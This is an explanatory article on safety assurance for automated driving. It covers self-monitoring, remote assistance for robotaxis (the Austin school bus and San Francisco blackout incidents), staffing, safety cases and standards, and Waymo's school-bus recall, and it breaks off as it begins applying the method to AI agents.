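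Driver monitoring already existed, so the new part was an equivalent estimate for the automation. de Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, built one for a Volvo with a Level 2 assistant called Pilot Assist. The team included researchers from Delft University of Technology and several companies. They divided the route into 10-metre segments and gave each road condition a coefficient *x* between 0 (automation impossible) and 1 (no effect). The score for a segment is

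*A* = 5 × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

A main highway with clear markings in good weather scores 5. Light rain multiplies the score by 0.83, lowering it to 4.15, and roadworks multiply it by a further 0.75, lowering it to 3.11. Under the middle of three thresholds, 3.76, the automation counts as available in light rain but not when there are also roadworks. The software finds the next point on the route where availability changes and uses the expected speed to calculate the time until the vehicle reaches it. At 100 km/h, a change 2 kilometres ahead is 72 seconds away.

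Seven drivers, all employees of the companies involved, tested the system for 70 hours on Swedish roads. Most predicted times were within 20 seconds of the actual ones. The car notified drivers 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation, and they typically switched it off with 20 to 25 seconds to spare. This handover is much less rushed than a ten-second request, and it suits changes that a map can predict. However, a 20-second error could still leave a driver with only ten seconds.

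The system's predictions of whether Pilot Assist would be available had an F1 score of roughly 98 to 99%. De Campos and colleagues caution that repeated corrections to the route data may have helped, and that they did not set out to show that the method generalises. More importantly, they checked the predictions against the availability that Pilot Assist itself reported, within limits the team had set on suitable roads. They did not check whether it was driving correctly, so a prediction that it would be available counted as a success even if Pilot Assist had misread the scene.

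The comparison therefore depends on how accurately the car assesses itself, and a silent failure can lead to the wrong recommendation. With the crate on a clear, dry motorway, the automation scores 5 while the driver, looking at a phone, scores poorly. The system would recommend leaving the automation in control. A driver who had looked up and seen the crate would have to overrule that advice.

A useful comparison would need an estimate of how likely the perception model is to be wrong in the current scene, calibrated against its real errors. The monitors in the previous sections try to provide this, with modest success. The time until such an error is also hard to estimate. Fatigue builds up gradually and roadworks have a known position, but a model can misread a crate without warning. Choosing the better of the driver and the automation is not enough if neither is fit to drive, because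 the car then needs a safe place to stop.

### Level 3 on the market in late 2026

Mercedes and BMW, the first manufacturers to sell Level 3 systems in Europe, are both moving away from them for the time being, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. A Chinese trade report, 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), says BMW plans to stop offering its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series and to improve its supervised assistance instead. Mercedes is shifting its emphasis to MB.Drive Assist Pro, which works in more places but requires constant supervision. The Ukrainian site Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reports that Mercedes has dropped Level 3 from new cars in the United States because it proved too limited in real conditions, and that the company does not expect fully autonomous cars before 2030.

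Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 technology was ready for use, but shelved the project before launch, reportedly because of cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand. Analysts quoted in the Chinese report see similar problems across the segment, saying the systems work in few places, cost a lot and are little used. According to the report, the manufacturer is also partly responsible while the car drives itself, which raises validation costs and legal risk.

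These reasons are mainly commercial, so the withdrawals do not show that Level 3 handovers were unsafe. But the cost of validation is related to the detection problem, because a manufacturer that lets drivers look away has to show that the car will detect when it reaches its limits.

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a proposed supplement listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a lane-keeping system approved under the new rules would no longer fall under Regulation No. 157.

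A return to Level 2 makes the driver responsible for noticing silent failures. In the track study, drivers who only had to monitor did better than those with a tablet, but DEKRA's *Automated driving* notes that some takeovers were very difficult even without a side task.

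## Asking a remote person for help

When a driverless taxi can't resolve a situation by itself, it has to stop or ask someone elsewhere for help. The companies that run these vehicles employ people in operations centres to answer such requests. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses SAE's definition of remote assistance, which is information or advice that a remote person gives to a driverless vehicle. The vehicle still drives itself, whereas in remote driving the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

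### How a request works

In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their procedures in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls:

1. The vehicle recognises that the situation is unusual and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request with information about the scene and a proposed plan.
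3. An agent, who has access to the vehicle's exterior cameras and sensors, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
4. The vehicle checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely.

Waymo's vehicles sometimes request help without stopping first. According to Waymo's letter, a vehicle may request more context even when it could proceed confidently. It keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. Agents take requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular vehicles, and most exchanges last seconds.

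A vehicle that can ask for remote assistance still needs its own automated fallback in case nobody answers. Aurora says its driverless trucks would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Remote driving needs a much faster connection than remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published after the letters, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. The same delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice.

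Some companies also allow a little remote driving. Tesla lets a remote operator take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and never exceeding 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph with fixed steering angles to leave a fast road. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Remote assistance begins when the vehicle detects that it needs help. If its perception model misses a pedestrian without detecting the error, the vehicle sends no request, and a remote agent who isn't watching the vehicle can't notice the mistake.

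### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street had two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and the road dry.

An empty Waymo vehicle approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the street. The Waymo vehicle sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by in the lane next to the Waymo vehicle, the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

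These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, which does not give a cause. The NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

In this incident, the vehicle did what designers of self-monitoring systems want. It stopped, detected its uncertainty and sent a relevant question to a human. The human's answer was wrong and led the vehicle to leave a safe state and make an illegal manoeuvre.

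The wording may have made a mistake more likely because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of vehicle, or saw a school bus with its signals off. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or meant.

The companies say that a vehicle can reject bad advice, but this protection works better when the vehicle can check the advice against its own sensor data. It can refuse an agent's suggested path through a parked car, for example, because it can detect the car. If an agent reports that a bus has no active signals, the vehicle has little to check the answer against, because it could not determine this itself. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

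Asking for help can even raise the error rate. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle's own judgement is wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the agent fails to correct, and *g* the probability that the agent overturns a correct judgement. If the vehicle always follows the answer, then

P(wrong after asking) = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*g*

Suppose that agents miss 10% of the vehicle's errors and wrongly overturn 0.5% of its correct judgements:

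| Vehicle wrong without help | Wrong after asking |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

With these invented figures, help makes the vehicle about five times safer in the first row and about five times less safe in the last. A vehicle should therefore request help only when its own judgement is fairly likely to be wrong, which requires a well-calibrated estimate of its own errors. Alternatively, the system could give the agent's answer less weight, for example by letting the agent keep a vehicle stopped but not release it without further evidence.

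### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. A vehicle would sometimes ask a remote person to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, says the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some vehicles stopped on already congested streets, waiting for an answer.

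In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In at least 96% of them the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 vehicles had entered the outage zone, so many of them must have stopped more than once, although some reports treat 1,593 as the number of vehicles. Waymo's vehicles made about one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some of the stops may not have been at dark signals.

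San Francisco's county transportation authority reports that at least three stopped Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services (SFCTA, 2026). An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that day. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline, so the overload that stranded the vehicles also made them harder to report.

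Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that it should have done so as soon as the vehicles began to have trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many vehicles at once. Waymo said it had kept the service running so that passengers could reach their destinations.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, not to lost connections. Still, a power cut can darken traffic signals, increase requests for help and weaken the network that carries them. It would then be a common-cause failure, impairing both the vehicle's ability to decide for itself and its access to remote help.

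### What "more decisively" trades away

Waymo responded by updating its software to give vehicles information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

Better information explains part of this change. A vehicle that detects no light at a junction has to decide whether the signal has lost power or its cameras have missed the light. News of an outage makes a power loss more likely, so the vehicle has a sound reason to ask for help less often. But the same news can mislead the vehicle if power has returned to one block and glare hides a red light there.

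The update also removes a human check from some crossings. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. If a vehicle misreads an officer's gesture and no longer asks for confirmation, it will act on a mistake that an agent might have caught.

Fewer checks could still be the better choice. If the vehicles are almost always right at dark signals, confirmation prevents few errors and, as calculated above, can even add some. The delays also held up an ambulance. To judge whether fewer checks are better, an outsider would need to know how often agents changed the vehicle's decision at a dark signal, and how often the change was correct. Waymo has published neither figure. The 7,000 crossings do not settle the question either, because agents confirmed some of them.

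### Why average staffing misleads

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour and that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is

1,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 8.3

A company could not run this service with exactly eight agents, because requests arrive unevenly. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for call centres, estimates the waiting time if requests arrive independently and handling times vary randomly around the average:

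| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 s |
| 10 | 49% | 9 s |
| 12 | 18% | 1.4 s |
| 15 | 3% | 0.1 s |

Twelve agents look sufficient for normal demand, but not if a power failure makes each of the 1,000 vehicles ask for help ten times an hour. Answering all those requests would keep 83 agents busy, and the 12 on duty can answer only 1,440 an hour. After six minutes, more than 500 vehicles are stuck. The queue stops growing when about 856 are waiting or receiving an answer, because a waiting vehicle cannot send another request. Each request then takes about 36 minutes.

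This model assumes harsher conditions than the San Francisco blackout, when many vehicles resolved their questions without remote help. But it shows how little warning a company may get, because nearly all the data on staffing comes from ordinary days, when the service works almost perfectly.

Requests for help tend to arrive together because vehicles in one city share the same weather, street closures and power supply, and usually run the same software. A situation that confuses one vehicle will probably confuse many others within minutes. A company that sizes its team by the average request rate wrongly assumes that requests are independent, like an engineer who multiplies the failure probabilities of two components that can fail from the same cause.

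Researchers had studied the staffing problem before the blackout. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analysed how many agents a support centre needs when requests arrive in batches, and how staffing affects the support's reliability and the vehicles' safety. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an extreme case in which automated vehicles do all US driving and need remote drivers at the same time. It compares an estimated workforce of 19,072 operators with 147,000 requests, or almost eight requests per operator.

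A company is unlikely to employ enough people for such a peak. It can instead reduce the number of requests, prepare reserves or take vehicles off the road before the queue grows.

### What the companies disclosed

Markey's office asked all seven companies how often their vehicles request help, and every one refused to say. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. The letters and follow-up correspondence did reveal where the agents work and how long a signal takes to travel one way:

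| Company | Location of agents | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

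Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, almost three per vehicle. That may be plenty on a normal day. But if 800 vehicles in one city each asked for help at a dark traffic signal every five minutes, they would send 9,600 requests an hour, more than the agents could answer even without requests from other cities.

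About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this a safety risk because road rules differ and distance adds delay. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules where its cars operate, and that only its US staff handle complex tasks such as responding to a collision. The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving every agent to the United States would not have prevented that error.

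The report's emphasis on transmission delay also seems misplaced for vehicles that drive themselves. A difference of 100 milliseconds is small when the whole exchange takes seconds, and during the blackout some vehicles waited for minutes. The total time from request to answer would be more informative, particularly for the slowest 1% of requests. Waymo says only that the average is "a matter of seconds".

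Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests that its vehicles have become better at passing obstacles, but shares do not show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell.

### Is the assistant driving?

The companies maintain that remote agents do not drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its agents answer specific questions and that the vehicle may use or reject their answers. In its letter, Waymo adds that requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions in real time, which the vehicle always handles itself.

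In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that this describes who is in charge but not who does the work. Recognising the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, so a person who supplies the colour is doing part of the driving. Waymo had described an agent's information as just one additional input, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. On this view, a vehicle may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help.

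In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith looks at what the vehicle does while it waits. A vehicle that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition fits the definition of Level 4. If the vehicle merely pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate.

The companies have a point about timing, because an agent with a slow connection is much less dangerous when the vehicle can still brake for a child by itself. But the Austin incident supports Koopman's main argument, because the vehicle stayed still until a person answered "No", then drove on. Whatever the legal label, an agent whose answer can set a vehicle moving is a safety-critical component with its own error rate. Koopman's test is whether the vehicle and the agent together are acceptably safe.

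### Designing the question, the default and the overload plan

A good question asks for one visible fact and allows the agent to be unsure. It should also tell the agent what the vehicle will do with each answer. For a stopped school bus, the question could be "Are any red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out?", with these responses:

| Answer | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Stays stopped |
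| No | Stays stopped until its own cameras also show no lights or arms for several seconds |
| Cannot tell | Stays stopped and asks a second agent |
| No answer within 20 seconds | Stays stopped and repeats the request with a higher priority |

Only one of these answers can release the vehicle, and only with supporting evidence. If the cameras cannot supply that evidence, a second agent could confirm the answer. Two agents looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake, so the second should have a different view or a longer clip. A company can measure its agents' error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers, including scenes of buses with their signals on, into their training and regular tests.

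What the vehicle does by default when it gets no answer should depend on where it is waiting. It should stay stopped behind a school bus, but not in the middle of an intersection. A vehicle approaching an unlit traffic light should therefore send its question before it enters the intersection, and enter only if it can get across without a reply. If the answer takes too long, it should turn onto another road or pull over where it blocks nobody, provided its perception is good enough for that manoeuvre.

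An overload plan needs a trigger that works within minutes. One option is to stop accepting new trips when the average wait for an agent passes 30 seconds, and to send vehicles away from the affected area if the wait keeps rising. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and says it will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more agents or transfer requests to another centre when necessary.

When several vehicles ask for help for the same reason, one answer can also serve them all. A remote agent who establishes that the traffic signals along a street are out could tell every vehicle nearby, which would prevent hundreds of identical requests. A wrong answer would reach all of those vehicles too, so the answer should expire quickly, and each vehicle should still check the signals at its own junction.

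The remaining requests need to be prioritized. A vehicle in front of a fire engine should come first, then any that are trapping others, since Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another during the blackout. Emergency services need a separate line whose staff are not also answering vehicles. According to KQED, a California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

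Some vehicles will need someone to come in person, and the event that disabled the vehicle may delay that person too. On 4 July 2026, several Waymo vehicles in San Francisco ran out of battery power in heavy traffic before a fireworks show. The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that tow trucks could not get through and the vehicles stayed there for two hours. Before a large event, a company can limit how many vehicles enter the area, require each one to have enough charge to leave, and station recovery crews inside.

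## Showing that the whole system is safe enough

A robotaxi company can have a good monitor, a tested fallback and a well-staffed operations centre and still run an unsafe service, because all three may fail in the same conditions. An assessor therefore has to judge the whole system. The usual tool is a safety case, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. Someone must approve it before deployment, and the company must maintain it for as long as the system operates.

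### Four claims under one

For a vehicle with a learned model, the top claim could be that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD, even when the model is wrong. That claim rests on four others:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Engineers have specified the model's competence | An ODD with measurable limits, and error rates for this version of the model in each part of it, measured by people who did not build the model |
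| The monitor detects departures in time | The share of the model's real errors that the monitor misses, and the delay before each alarm |
| The fallback works in those conditions | Tests of the fallback in the same rain, darkness or traffic that defeated the model |
| Whoever receives control can act | Response times of the slowest drivers, error rates of remote agents, and waiting times during an overload |

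A simple calculation shows how much each sub-claim matters. Let λ be the rate of dangerous model errors, *m* the share that the monitor misses or catches too late, *f* the share of the remaining errors that the fallback or the person fails to handle, and *c* the probability that an unhandled error injures someone. Then

injury rate = λ*c* [ *m* + (1 − *m*)*f* ]

Suppose the model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 10% of them, the fallback fails in 1% of the rest, and one unhandled error in 100 injures someone. The system would then cause about 1.1 injuries per million hours, 92% of them from errors the monitor misses. Making the fallback ten times as reliable would reduce the rate only to 1.0, while halving the monitor's misses would reduce it to 0.6.

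The formula also shows that the acceptable miss rate varies between vehicles, because it depends on how often the model makes errors. With a target of one injury per million hours, this monitor could miss about 9% of errors. If the model made errors ten times as often, the fallback's failures alone would use up the allowance, so the monitor could not miss any. If errors were ten times rarer, the car would meet the target without a monitor.

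Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to show that a model can be out of its depth for different reasons. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data covered, because of how engineers configured the training. Engineers can find the first problem by reviewing the ODD and the second by reviewing the data, but they can find the third only by testing the model for errors.

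### What the standards leave to the manufacturer

Four standards cover parts of this argument:

| Standard | What it requires for a learned model and its monitor | Does it set a maximum miss rate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rate each hazard, then design mechanisms that detect and control malfunctions | Only for hardware faults |
| ISO 21448 | Find the conditions in which a working system behaves dangerously, and set criteria for the remaining risk | No |
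| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, argue that it meets the requirements, and monitor it in use | No |
| UL 4600 | Build a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, and track whether its claims stay true | No |

For the most serious hazards, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, with at least 99% coverage of single hardware faults. These targets don't cover errors such as software misreading a pedestrian. The standard treats software mistakes as systematic, so engineers control them through careful development and testing instead of assigning them a failure rate.

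ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers use testing to discover the unknown hazardous scenarios so that they can deal with them. The manufacturer must decide how much risk from such scenarios is acceptable, justify that limit and set targets for showing that the vehicle meets it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approach of both standards to AI components in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard, gives assessors a long list of topics that a safety case must address. Neither sets a pass mark for the monitor. This is reasonable, since the right pass mark depends on the model's error rate and on the fallback, but it lets the manufacturer propose the one its own product must meet. The assessor's independence and skill therefore matter a great deal.

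The new UN rules take a similar approach. UN News reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring after deployment and a data recorder. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* say the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

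The regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote, but under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object. Draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. This timetable fits the January 2027 date that the secretary of the responsible UN working party gave to AFP, as reported by CTV News. The UN forum also approved a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement. Members of that agreement, including the United States, apply such rules through their national law.

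### How much driving without a failure is enough

If a vehicle fails with probability *p* in each encounter, the probability of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = 3.0 and *p* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It applies to miles and hours as well as encounters:

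| Claim at 95% confidence | Exposure needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Less than one wrong move per 10,000 stopped school buses | 30,000 encounters |
| Fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average | 250 million miles |
| Less than one failure per 100 million hours, the strictest hardware target in ISO 26262 | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for one vehicle |

One failure raises the 3.0 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A company that sees one wrong move at a school bus would therefore need about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

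The rule assumes that failures are independent, that future driving resembles past driving and that the software does not change. The last assumption is rarely true. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo vehicles drove about two million miles a week. At that pace, driving 250 million miles would take almost two and a half years, and the company would release many new software versions in that time. Engineers can argue that evidence from an old version still applies because most of the software is the same, but they must show that the changed part cannot affect the claim.

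Monitor misses are also much harder to count than alarms. An alarm leaves a record that someone can review, but a miss looks like ordinary driving unless a crash, a complaint or a later check of the data reveals it. Suppose that a model is wrong in 1,000 of a million encounters and the monitor catches 900 of those errors. The other 100 are spread among almost a million encounters with no alarm. If reviewers check a random 10,000 of these encounters, they should expect to find about one miss. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, they would have to find around 100, which here means reviewing every encounter without an alarm.

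Reviewers could focus on suspicious moments, such as hard braking or a disagreement with a larger model run after the trip. This finds more errors for the same effort, but reviewers cannot directly estimate the overall error rate from a sample chosen this way.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and they solve it by comparing two independent searches. If a company finds 30 errors, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. If both searches tend to find the same conspicuous errors, the true total is higher than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither search could detect.

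### Tests before release and indicators after it

Waiting for rare failures takes too long, so engineers also cause them. In fault injection, they cut power to a lidar, freeze a camera image or delete a pedestrian from the model's output, and then check whether the rest of the system responds in time. Deleting the pedestrian tests the monitor and fallback without anyone having to find out what would make the model miss a person. However, the model's internal activity still looks normal, so this test cannot evaluate a monitor that reads that activity. Fault injection also doesn't show how often real faults occur, or whether engineers have thought of the right ones to inject.

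In shadow operation, a new model or monitor processes live data from the vehicle without controlling it. Engineers can measure its false alarms in real traffic without causing unnecessary stops, and compare its decisions with those of the current system. The comparison misses errors that both systems make. It also cannot show what would have happened if the new system had been driving, such as how the car behind would have reacted when it braked.

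After release, UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold that is linked to a claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. The following examples use invented thresholds:

| Sub-claim | Indicator | Threshold for reviewing the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Traffic-rule violations per 10,000 stopped school buses | More than 1 |
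| Detection | Share of errors found after trips for which the monitor raised no alarm | More than 10% |
| Fallback | Share of stops that block a lane for over two minutes | More than 1% |
| Recipient | Share of requests that a remote agent answers wrongly in tests | More than 0.5% |

The detection indicator depends on somebody finding the errors after the trip. If a company records only the errors its monitor flags, the indicator will be 0% however poor the monitor is.

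### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's problems with school buses show how errors come to light when a vehicle does not report them itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company had designed its vehicles to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a vehicle yielding to a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

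The sensors were working, and the vehicles had already begun to yield to the buses. The error was in a later decision, so a hardware check would have found nothing wrong, and an OOD detector would probably not have flagged the image of a bus. Mileage from an older version is also not enough to show that a new release is safe. Waymo had passed 100 million miles the month before, and the features for priority vehicles had existed earlier without causing this behaviour.

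Outsiders exposed much of the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report about a vehicle that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September, near students who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded violations, and the school district counted 19 since the start of the school year in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a vehicle drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

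Waymo's own checks also worked to some extent. Its field monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a vehicle slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued, which Waymo later determined was the first known case. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. However, it was the company that was monitoring the fleet, and the recall report does not mention any vehicle detecting its own mistake.

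Waymo updated its vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them on 10 December. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. The school district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the vehicles involved may not have received the update yet. According to Education Week (2026), the district had documented 23 violations by late January and said they had continued after the recall. One of the January incidents involved a remote agent's wrong answer, so the later violations may not all have had the original cause.

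On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The position a month later was as follows:

| Established | Under investigation |
|---|---|
| The August 2025 release led vehicles to pass stopped school buses | Whether the update fully corrected that behaviour |
| Violations continued after Waymo had finished the update | What caused the later violations |
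| Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update | Whether Waymo must do more |

The third finding does not show that the rate of violations stayed the same. The update ended eight weeks after the first known event and nearly 51 weeks before the query. Even allowing for school holidays, more incidents could have occurred in the longer period after the update at a lower weekly rate. The number of vehicles and the effort spent looking for violations may also have changed.

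Waymo says it has improved its vehicles' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because a violation leads to one only if someone records it and the authorities act on it. Schools also close for much of the summer, so there are fewer opportunities for violations.

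The missing number is how often the vehicles encounter stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and also asked how the company had learned of each incident. With both answers, an assessor could calculate an incident rate and compare the incidents Waymo found with those outsiders found. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency's summary of the query marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

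Many school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them illegally. If a driverless car wrongly cuts off a cyclist, there is usually no outside footage, and the cyclist may not report it. Public counts of errors therefore depend partly on which errors other people film or report, and the errors they miss could be just as common.

### Failures elsewhere in the chain

Other Waymo recalls in 2026 concern different sub-claims. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a vehicle on a faster road may detect a lane that is too flooded to drive through, then slow down without stopping. A test that measured only detection would have counted these cases as successes, even though the vehicle's response was inadequate.

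In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The other followed 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California had already banned Waymo's vehicles from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on the problem. Restricting the ODD this way is a sound response when engineers can't yet trust the vehicle to detect a closed freeway lane, because the vehicle no longer encounters one.

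### What a good crash record can support

Waymo has published much more favourable evidence about crashes. Its vehicles were in 82% fewer injury crashes than expected from human benchmarks, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. The company estimates that there were 841 fewer injury crashes as a result. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

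This is strong evidence for the top claim for injuries on city streets. It covers the whole system in real traffic, including errors that no monitor caught. But it does not show that the monitor is good. A fleet can have few crashes because its model rarely makes a dangerous mistake, or because other road users get out of the way, even if the vehicles seldom detect their own errors.

The comparison also has limits as a forecast. Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets, so the result is not evidence about freeways. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. And the total combines many software versions, so a defect in the newest one would hardly change it.

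The school-bus violations barely show up in these statistics because none of the known ones caused a crash. But by the rule of three, 19 violations without a collision are still compatible with a collision in about 15% of such violations. A low overall crash rate can't rule out a risk that high, since encounters with stopped school buses are a small part of all driving.

Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and uses a separate method to evaluate whether a system is ready for the road. Assessors should also separate the two, because the crash record is evidence about versions that have already driven. Approval of the next version also depends on what has changed and on new evidence for each sub-claim the change could affect.

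## Applying the method to language models and software agents

A company that deploys an AI agent in its accounts department needs much the same evidence as a robotaxi company. An agent here means a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, step by step until it finishes a task or stops.

Each part of the automotive design has a counterpart, but none carries over completely:

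| Vehicle | Agent | Where the mapping breaks |
|---|---|---|
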